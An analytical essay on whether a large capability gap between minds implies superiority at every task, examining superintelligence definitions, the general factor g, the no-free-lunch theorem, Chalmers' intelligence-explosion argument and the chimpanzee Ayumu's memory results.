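# Does a Large Capability Gap Make One Mind Better at Everything?

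## What it means for one mind to be far more capable than another

People who write about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a sufficiently advanced machine would stand to humans as humans stand to ants or apes, and so nothing that humans find hard would be hard for it. Optimists who expect such a machine to bring abundance use this comparison, and so do pessimists who expect humans to lose any conflict with it. Both infer from a capability gap, meaning a measured or supposed difference in ability between two minds, that the more capable mind would be better at nearly everything. That conclusion is a much stronger claim than the existence of a gap, and it depends on several assumptions about minds and tasks that most versions of the argument leave unstated.

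A popular version appeared on the blog Wait But Why (2015), which ranks living things on a staircase of intelligence and puts a future machine on the steps above us. Two steps up, the machine would do things we could not comprehend even if it tried to explain them. Near the top, it would be as far above us as we are above ants, and inventing a better car engine would be as easy for it as picking up a dropped pencil. The blog takes its general principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about advanced AI, who argues that there are "only problems that are hard to a certain level of intelligence" and that after a substantial rise in level "all of them will become obvious".

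Yudkowsky's principle combines two ideas. The first is that difficulty depends on who is trying, which is plainly right, since long division is hard for a six-year-old and routine for an accountant. The second is that each mind has a single level of ability that determines how hard every problem will be for it. Someone can accept the first idea without accepting the second.

Humanity owes its dominant position on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, replies that a picture of a helpless animal doesn't explain what matters: which capacities would put humans in the animal's place, and how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who oppose it. Some comparisons with ants need less support. Newport,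 in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's point about indifference, that builders flatten an ant heap without any ill will towards ants. The computer scientist Conitzer imagines ants trying to align humans with the ants' interests, to suggest that a superior mind might have options for which we lack the concepts.

### Superiority by definition

The technical vocabulary goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His most famous conclusion was that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion", because designing machines is an intellectual activity and it could therefore design better machines than we can. Good also cited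 an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

Both deductions depend on the word "all". If the definition only required a machine to far surpass any human at most intellectual activities, machine design could be one of the exceptions, and the explosion would no longer follow.

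Later writers mostly prefer the word superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they accomplish things that no individual can. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The most often quoted wording comes from his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports that the book counts a mind as a superintelligence if it thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". A domain is a group of related tasks,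 such as chess, persuasion or mathematics. Wilks (2019), discussing a looser formula of Bostrom's that mentions only "many" domains, explains that the definition must require breadth because computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess.

General superiority, which means being better than another mind at every task that matters or at virtually every one, is therefore part of the definition of Good's and Bostrom's terms. Writers may define terms as they like, and it is fair to ask what a superintelligence would do if one existed. But it is a mistake to call a particular system superintelligent because it has a large lead on the tasks people happened to test, and then infer the rest of its abilities from the definition. The lead is evidence about the tested tasks, while the definition also covers all the others, and the system's superiority at those still has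 to be shown.

The forum post *Is superintelligence here already* mistakes superior skill at particular games for superior intelligence in general. In one sentence, it goes from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go and soon outplayed people at all three, to the conclusion that AI "has already far surpassed our own level of intelligence".

More careful speakers also rely on the definition. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, described superintelligence as "better at every cognitive task than any human" in a 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He compared the gap to the one between an average person and a mouse or an ant, and inferred that whoever had such a system would probably have a decisive advantage over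 everyone else. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, raised the objection that the cleverest people do not run the world, Bourgon answered that the abilities he has in mind include persuasiveness.

That answer makes clear what Bourgon is talking about, but it leaves open whether a machine that is brilliant at mathematics would also be persuasive. On that question, he argued that a mind with strong general ability can use it to improve where it is weak, as he has seen awkward people do when they set out to become more charismatic. If the same is true of machines, gaps in their abilities should tend to close. This is a better reason to expect general superiority than any definition, because it is a claim about how abilities develop, which evidence could support or refute.

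### Savant systems

A savant system is far above humans in one or a few domains and at or below them elsewhere. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) gives the pocket calculator and the protein-folding predictor as examples, which differ greatly in complexity but are both narrow. He compares a savant with a superintelligence by drawing two wheels, each with twenty spokes that represent domains. Distance from the hub represents performance, and a circle marks the human level. The savant reaches beyond the circle on two spokes and the superintelligence on seventeen. This hypothetical superintelligence fails to beat humans in three domains, but it still qualifies because the definition requires it to beat them only in "virtually all" domains.

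The philosopher Susan Schneider extends the term to systems with much broader abilities. Her examples, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, are chatbots of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation, which far exceeded people at some things and struggled with others as basic as counting. No chess program had anything like their range, and they were still not superintelligences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to go on having lopsided abilities of this sort, since its architecture differs so much from ours. That is a forecast, and it may fail. They also propose a rule of evidence which does not depend on the forecast and which constrains both sides. An excellent result on one type of test, an IQ test for instance, does not warrant conclusions about abilities beyond that type, and a bizarre failure at one task does not show that a system lacks broad ability. (They go further and deny that any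 single scale of intelligence could be more than arbitrary, which is a separate dispute.)

A savant can be dangerous. Sotos thinks savant software for biotechnology, in the hands of malicious people, is a more urgent danger than superintelligence. He adds that such software must come first, because excelling at everything includes excelling at biotechnology. Strictly, the two could arrive together, but superintelligence could not come earlier.

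### Four conclusions from one phrase

Someone told that one mind is "far more capable" than another may conclude that it is better on average, that it is better at every task, that it finds every task easy, or that it would win a conflict. To see how these claims differ, suppose two minds, A and B, take five tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
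|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 99 | 40 | 50 | 74.8 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 56 |
| A's lead | +35 | +30 | +49 | −20 | 0 | +18.8 |

A has average superiority, meaning a higher average score across the set, and its lead is wide. But it scores lower than B on Task 4 and ties on Task 5, so it is not better at every task. The average also depends on which tasks are in the set. If the set included five more tasks on which the two scored as they did on Task 4, B would lead by 58 to 57.4, even though neither mind had changed.

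"Better" compares two minds, while "easy" compares a mind with a task. Neither A nor B finds Task 5 easy, since each earns only half the points. If A's scores rose to 61 on Task 4 and 51 on Task 5, A would be better than B at everything but would still miss almost half the points on Task 5. A mind can also find a task easy without being better at it than another mind. Two adults who both find noughts and crosses easy will draw every game.

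No mind could literally find every task easy. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that is beyond every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Someone who likes the ant comparison can accept this, because the comparison usually concerns problems that have solutions humans struggle to reach. Fox also recalls how badly past claims that "no machine will ever do X" have aged, including one about beating a top professional at Go, which is a reason for caution in naming any task at which machines will never surpass humans.

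Who wins a conflict depends on which tasks decide it. If Task 4 decides a conflict between A and B, B wins. If A can choose the deciding task, A needs only one decisive lead. Bourgon's example of Europeans arriving with guns among people who had never seen one fits this pattern, since better weapons could decide a battle whatever the other side did better. But the more intelligent side does not win every encounter. Sotos notes that snakes bite some five million people a year and that about a hundred thousand of them die. Snakes are hardly a rival to humanity as a whole, so these figures are evidence about single encounters more than about who dominates.

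Only one of these claims follows logically from another. If a mind is better at every task, it is also better on average, whatever tasks go into the average. Any other link between the claims needs evidence. For example, a person can consistently deny that a machine would be better at everything and still fear losing a conflict with it, or expect it to be generally better and still doubt that everything would be easy for it.

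### A large lead in one game

Chess shows what a well-measured gap looks like. Players there have an Elo rating, a score for competitive skill in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and every 400 points of lead multiply the odds in A's favour by ten. For a lead of 700 points the exponent is −1.75, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.0178), or about 0.98. A should take about 98% of the points, perhaps by winning 96 games in a hundred and drawing the other four.

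The best chess engines are rated more than 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800, Garry Kasparov at 2795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Magnus Carlsen's human record at 2882, and the best engines above 3600. For an ordinary person, Stafford writes, facing one of these engines is "like playing chess with God". But these ratings measure only chess. The club player's 800-point lead over the beginner is not evidence that the club player is better at any other game, or at cooking.

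The rating scale also has no natural zero. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction. Human ratings come from games between humans, and engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so the two pools have separate baselines. Comparing ratings across the pools is reliable only if many games connect them, and grandmasters now rarely play serious games against engines. The engines are clearly far stronger, but the figure of 700 points is rough.

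Even within chess, a player that is much stronger overall can be weaker at parts of the game. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* and its comments describe two such weaknesses in a dominant engine. One is the fortress, a position in which the weaker side can wall itself off and hold a draw although the engine still reports an advantage. The other is a composed puzzle, a couple of hundred moves long, that humans can solve because each move forces the next, but that has too many branches for the computer to search. Programmers could probably fix the trouble with fortresses, according to the discussion. Good had worried about the opposite error, in which a win overstates skill. A program might beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which he called a "hollow victory", so he recommended shuffling the pieces on the back row before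 each game to make memorised openings useless.

### The steps the inference needs

Anyone who argues that a mind with a large lead on some tasks will find everything easy and get its way has to establish four things.

1. Abilities rise together. A mind far ahead on the tasks that people have tested must be ahead on the untested ones too. Otherwise it may be a savant system.
2. Past gaps predict future ones. The distance between humans and other animals must be a guide to the distance between humans and whatever comes next, even if the two have different causes.
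3. Tasks have headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion offers choosing a place for lunch as a task that may have almost none.
4. Ability turns into results. A superior plan still has to work on a world that contains delays, shortages and opponents. If the plan calls for a transmitter every thousand feet across the globe, to borrow an example from Sotos, the planner has to wait until someone has built them.

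## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Among humans, abilities rise together on average. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in different school subjects and found that those who did well in one tended to do well in the others. Results in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. The correlation was 0.45 even between mathematics and telling musical notes apart, which seem to have little to do with each other. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and visual puzzles.

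### How one factor comes out of many tests

Spearman's explanation was that one general ability contributes to every score. This is the general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tasks, and psychologists write it as g. In modern notation, a person's score on test j is

x_j = λ_j g + s_j

where g is the person's standing on the general factor and s_j covers everything specific to that test, including luck. The number λ_j is the test's loading, or how strongly scores on it depend on g. All the scores are in standard deviations, a unit of spread: about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

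If the tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings, and three tests are enough to calculate the loadings. Spearman's correlations were 0.83 for classics and French, 0.78 for classics and English, and 0.67 for French and English. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.966, which is the square of the loading for classics, so that loading is about 0.98. The loadings for French and English are then 0.84 and 0.79.

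With a fourth subject, we can check whether one factor is enough. If it is, multiplying the correlation between classics and French by the correlation between English and mathematics should give the same product as pairing the four subjects in either of the other two ways. Spearman's figures give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal. In larger sets of tests, the mismatch was too big to be chance, and later psychologists added factors for groups of related tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* explains that many current models are hierarchies with g at the top because scores on these group factors also correlate with one another. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, which leaves plenty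 of room for people to be good at one thing and bad at another.

Critics object that g is a statistical artefact. Factor analysis, the technique that extracts g, uses only the correlations between test scores, and it finds a general factor whenever they are all positive, whatever the cause. Suppose people have two unrelated abilities, X and Y. One test depends on X with weight 0.7 and on Y with weight 0.3, another has the weights reversed, and chance supplies the rest of each score. The two tests will correlate at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A set of such tests would yield a general factor even though no general ability produced it.

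Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, proposed a version of this with many small mental processes in place of X and Y. Each test draws on some of these processes, and any two tests have some in common. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* calls the positive manifold in this model "essentially a measurement artifact", because the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one attribute. Nobody seems able to build such tests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has defended a similar objection to g. A participant in the forum discussion *g a statistical myth* thought that one of Shalizi's critics had read him uncharitably, but would have found Shalizi more compelling if he had also offered a credible theory of thought that fits the data without anything like g.

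Mutualism, a candidate for such a theory, proposes that abilities help each other grow, so they become correlated even if they begin separate. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested it on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a theory with g as the cause. The evidence covers only two abilities over a short period, so it does not settle where the whole positive manifold comes from.

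The cause of the correlations between test scores matters less for predictions about people than for predictions about a different kind of mind. Whatever the cause, a person who is far ahead on ten varied tests will probably be ahead on the eleventh. If g reflects a resource that all thinking uses, such as speed, then any mind with much more of it should do better at nearly everything. But if human test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping human processes, a mind made of other processes need not show the same pattern.

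### How large a gap would have to be

A simple model shows what the human correlations would imply about a capability gap. Suppose two individuals differ by d standard deviations in g and take a task with a loading of 0.6, which is about average for mental tests. The general factor gives the stronger one an expected lead of 0.6d. Scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the part specific to the task must have one of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Both individuals have a specific part of their own, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. The weaker individual does better whenever this difference outweighs the lead. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability of that is

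P = Φ(−0.6d / 1.13)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z. For d = 3 this is Φ(−1.59), or about 0.056. The table applies the formula to other gaps and to a set of 100 tasks, assuming that a special strength at one task says nothing about special strengths at the others.

| Gap in g (d) | Chance that the stronger one is worse at a given task | Expected number of losses in 100 tasks | Chance of losing at least one of the 100 |
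|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 30 | almost 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 14 | almost 1 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 5.6 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On the usual IQ scale a standard deviation is 15 points, so a gap of three standard deviations is like the one between someone with an IQ of 100 and someone with an IQ of 145, which is enormous by human standards. The stronger person is certainly better on average, but the weaker one is almost certain to be better at something. With a gap of six standard deviations, the stronger person has a 93% chance of being better at everything. The ant comparison is therefore based on a sound idea, that a large enough lead in a common factor outweighs particular weaknesses. A difference in that single number can be enough to make one mind better at everything, or nearly everything.

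However, the result depends heavily on the loading. With a gap of six and a loading of only 0.1, the weaker individual still wins about a third of the time. The result also depends on how uneven each individual's abilities are. Suppose the stronger individual is a machine whose task-specific strengths and weaknesses vary five times as much as a person's, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 0.8. With the same gap of six, it would be worse than the person at about 19% of tasks.

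There is a reason to expect a wider scatter in machines. The forum post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* attributes much of the human general factor to the fact that humans have approximately the same architecture. Most people can see, remember and speak, and they have decent intuitions about physical objects. AI models may have any of these abilities without the others, and the post accordingly predicts weaker correlations between their scores. A commenter agreed that AI has no general factor, but made one large exception for the raw amount of computation. (Whether scores on AI benchmarks do have a general factor is an empirical question, as it is for animals.)

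In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and wrote that "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." He added that it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* reproduces the passage. Bostrom is right, and the model doesn't contradict him, even though the score is about 424 standard deviations above the human average. If the model applied to this AI, a human would have no realistic hope of beating it at anything with an ordinary loading. But an IQ score predicts other abilities because researchers have measured how those abilities go together in people. Nobody has measured how they go together in this AI, so we can't use its score to predict what else it can do.

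### The case against any single scale

Others deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) compared the usual picture of intelligence to loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a future machine far louder still. He wrote that no scientific evidence supports ranking animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas along one line. In his view, intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, and different minds combine them in different amounts, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine to outdo us at everything, just as no industrial machine beats an average person at every physical task.

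Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case for this view. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Reducing this to one number would require listing the types of task, weighting each one, measuring performance on all of them and combining the results. One scheme might give a score of 3.56, but another that is about equally plausible would give a very different score. It is also unclear which types of task belong on the list. Working out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of sophisticated processing, and researchers have long tried to make computers do it, yet it has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles.

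Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one domain. Their main example is image-labeling software. An engineer can make it mislabel a photograph by changing the image in ways that people cannot see. Some critics take this as proof that the software never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such systems respond consistently to image features that people do not notice. The software uses a different method from human vision and makes different mistakes. Human vision also makes mistakes, as optical illusions show, but people do not conclude from them that humans lack general intelligence.

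All this is good evidence that no ranking of minds is uniquely correct, but "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blogger's reply to Kelly, gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger, because each is far better at every one of these skills. Similarly, a mind that is better at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so it can be generally superior even if there is no single scale of intelligence. The weighting can change the order only when each mind is better than the other at some task.

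A commenter on the blog objected that we know the component skills of center field but not those of intelligence. The objection is fair, and we can answer it by saying which tasks the claim covers. The list may seem arbitrary to a philosopher, but it will still matter to us if it includes what we care about. The philosopher David Chalmers gave much the same answer when his colleague Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too centred on humans. But the longer and more varied the list, the harder it is for one mind to win at everything on it. A mind with a 99% chance of winning each of 100 unrelated tasks has only a 37% chance of winning them all. To do much better than that, it needs abilities that rise together.

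Chilson and Schwitzgebel forecast that AI's abilities will stay lopsided, but their argument does not fully support this. If a machine works differently from humans, we have reason to expect different errors, but we can't infer how many it will make. It could make some mistakes that no human would make and still make far fewer mistakes overall on the same task.

### Averaging over every possible problem

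No mind is better than any other if we give all possible problems the same weight, which someone might suggest doing to avoid an arbitrary choice of weights. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem holds that any two methods of searching for a good solution perform equally well on average over every possible problem.

For example, suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which either holds a coin or is empty, making eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens boxes until a coin turns up. Whichever box the searcher opens first holds a coin in four of the eight arrangements. If it is empty, either remaining box holds a coin in two of the four arrangements left, and if that one is empty too, the last box holds a coin in one of two. These odds are the same for every search strategy, including one that chooses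 the next box based on what the previous one held. When all arrangements have equal weight, the contents of one box carry no information about another, so a cleverer searcher does no better.

Now suppose the coins always come in neighbouring pairs, in the left and middle boxes or in the middle and right ones, equally often. A searcher who opens the middle box first always finds a coin immediately, while one who starts on the left does so only half the time. The theorem no longer applies, because six of the eight arrangements never occur. The real world is structured in this way. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that the problems of practical relevance in our universe are nothing like an even sample of all possible problems. It also cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who attribute part of the success of neural networks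 to physical regularities such as symmetry and the fact that things mostly affect what is near them.

The theorem therefore rules out very little that people hope for or fear. It excludes a mind that beats all others on an even average over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern. But it applies to humans too, and it allows for a machine that beats us at every problem we will ever meet. Yampolskiy is mistaken in suggesting that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. A rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so it does no better than any other on that average.

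Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a different set of weights in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed it in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π, and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the sum.

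These weights avoid the no-free-lunch result because they favour regular worlds over patternless ones. They also give every agent a single score, but a higher score means only that the agent does better on average. Suppose there are just two environments, whose programs are two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, for a score of 0.2375. Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8, for a score of 0.225. A has the higher measured intelligence, even though it does much worse than B in the second environment.

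The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. If another language made the second environment the simpler of the two and swapped the weights, A would score 0.1375 and B would lead with 0.2625. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths can differ by no more than some fixed number of bits, but that number may be large, and 20 bits are enough to multiply a weight by about a million. No general procedure can compute K, so anyone who uses the measure has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning it into a practical test would require further work. Their measure gives "more intelligent on the whole" a precise meaning that gives simpler environments more weight, but a higher score doesn't establish that one agent is better than another at any particular task.

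### Specialists against generalists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the best AI systems will be specialized rather than general. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem and the fact that resources are finite. A system that devotes its energy to a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over many, and a system that spread it over infinitely many would have practically nothing left for each. They find the same trade-off in evolution, where a trait that helps an organism live in one habitat often makes it worse at living in another. In machine learning, training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share a structure, but it can make a model worse at each of them if they require conflicting changes to it. Their main example of success is AlphaFold, which was designed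 specifically to predict protein structures. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could do that job as well.

On this view, humans are specialists too, and we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot see what we are missing. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and connects its million fibres to the brain in a scrambled order. The scrambling never changes, so no information is lost, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Yampolskiy also includes Chollet's example of a puzzle about routes between cities. People are fairly good at finding a short route through all the cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule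 that always goes to the farthest city next.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and that within those limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

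The specialisation argument is weaker against general superiority than it seems. It compares a generalist with a specialist that has the same resources, while general superiority is a comparison with humans. A general system might lose to AlphaFold at predicting proteins and still be far better at it than any person. A machine can also have so many more resources than a brain that a small share of them is enough for each task. One system can also contain many specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. They regard this as a concession to specialisation, but the user still has one system that does many things well.

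The paper's own goal resembles what it criticises. It proposes that researchers aim for a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and measure progress by how quickly the system learns. Such a system wouldn't be better than us at everything at any given time, but it could become better than us at any task it took up. That difference would hardly reassure anyone worried about the far more capable machine in the ant comparison.

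### An explosion without "intelligence"

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom's book treats intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bostrom writes equations for how this quantity grows. Davis, a computer scientist, expected him to call that a simplification, but thought that important conclusions depended on it, in particular that machines would go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Processing speed and memory are easy to measure, but nobody knows how they relate to the qualities that made Einstein exceptional.

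MIRI replied that Bostrom's argument does not need intelligence to be one-dimensional. To show this, it quoted a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. MIRI also expected advanced AI to specialise in some domains and neglect others. Bostrom himself says in his book that the argument does not need a single dimension, and suggests that a mind's abilities could be represented as a surface in a many-dimensional space. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also answers "No", but adds that humans still far outclass chimpanzees.

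That version comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. Each system has a positive number for its G and another for its H. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. We can create a system with more G than we have ourselves.
2. Among the systems that descend from us in this way, the ability to create G grows at least in proportion to G. If one system has 10% more G than another, the best system it can build has at least 10% more G than the best the other can build.
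3. For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G beyond which every such system has at least that much H.

Suppose the best machine we can build has 1.1 times our G. The best machine it can build then has at least 1.1 times its G, or 1.21 times ours. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ times ours, so it passes 100 times our level by the forty-ninth generation. If nothing prevents the machines from building their successors, G explodes, and the third assumption guarantees that H does too.

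G may not keep growing proportionally. Chalmers discusses the possibility that returns diminish, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain and then to one of 2.5%. But even if G explodes, and G is programming ability, the result is only a series of astonishing programmers. Whether they are also astonishing scientists, negotiators or generals depends entirely on the link between G and H, and that link has to be stronger than the kind of correlation psychologists measure. If our own G and H are both 1 and a system's H is 2 − 1/G, then H increases with every increase in G, and ranking systems by either one gives the same order. But H never reaches twice our level, which violates the third assumption. If H is instead 1 + log₁₀ G, the assumption holds because H has no upper limit, but a system would need 10⁹⁹ times our G to have 100 times our H. At 10% a generation, that takes about 2,400 generations.

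So MIRI is right that the argument doesn't need a single scale, but the argument still assumes, now explicitly, that abilities rise together. MIRI lists as one of the main open questions whether a self-improving program's other abilities would improve along with its programming or "lag far behind". It also sees no obvious reason to expect advanced AI to have a number even as informative as g. It does suggest that speed would help with a great many tasks at once. A machine that thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do all the same things given enough time. But most tasks have deadlines or rivals, so a faster thinker is better at them. Speed helps less when the work has to wait for something in the physical world, as in MIRI's example of a discovery that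 requires a new particle accelerator.

Chalmers offered two ways to make the link between G and H easier to satisfy. The link could hold only in some type of system that we could build and that would go on building its own type, rather than in every possible system. G could also lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to create systems that have H. A brilliant programmer with no gift for chemistry, for example, might write a program that is good at it. Bourgon expressed the same hope about minds repairing their own weaknesses. It is plausible for abilities that a designer can specify and test, but less plausible when nobody can tell quickly whether an attempt has succeeded. Chalmers suspected that enough capacities would follow G to make the explosion interesting, but he considered it an open question how far they correlate with G. He thought scientific ability was more likely than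 happiness to do so.

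## How humans and other animals compare, task by task

Humans are far ahead of other animals in language, mathematics and technology. If abilities always rose together, no animal should beat a healthy adult at any mental task, so every reported win by an animal tests that idea. But an animal can win for reasons that have little to do with thinking. It may have sharper senses or more training, or its human opponents may have a habit that usually helps but fails on this task.

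### Ayumu and the hidden numerals

In the most famous case of an animal outperforming humans, Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, beat university students at a memory task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested him, two other young chimpanzees and the mothers of all three against nine students. The chimpanzees already knew the order of the numerals. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds, too briefly for a person to look from one part of the screen to another. White squares then covered the numerals, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of the students came close. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa credited young chimpanzees with "an extraordinary working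 memory capability", better than that of human adults.

However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students had not practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the same task, and they matched him (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*). *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained people until they got 90% right. By then the original claim had already spread widely. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) corrects a 2012 blog post that had repeated it. Ayumu was also not a typical chimpanzee. Discover reported that his mother, Ai, did worse than the students, and Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* adds that chimpanzees and people had similar scores over the whole series of tests.

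So this win came from training. A handful of trained people is enough to refute the claim that humans can't do what Ayumu did, but not to show which species would do better on average with equal training. Someone trying the task for the first time will still lose to him. Whether humans are "better" at the task depends on whether that means what they can do now or what they could learn to do.

Ayumu may still outperform humans on a related task. Nine numerals appear and stay visible until the player touches the lowest, and then squares cover the other eight. He touched the first numeral after about two-thirds of a second and got more than 80% of the sequences right. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) reported that no human had yet shown the same speed and accuracy. This is weaker evidence than a contest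 in which trained people lost to him.

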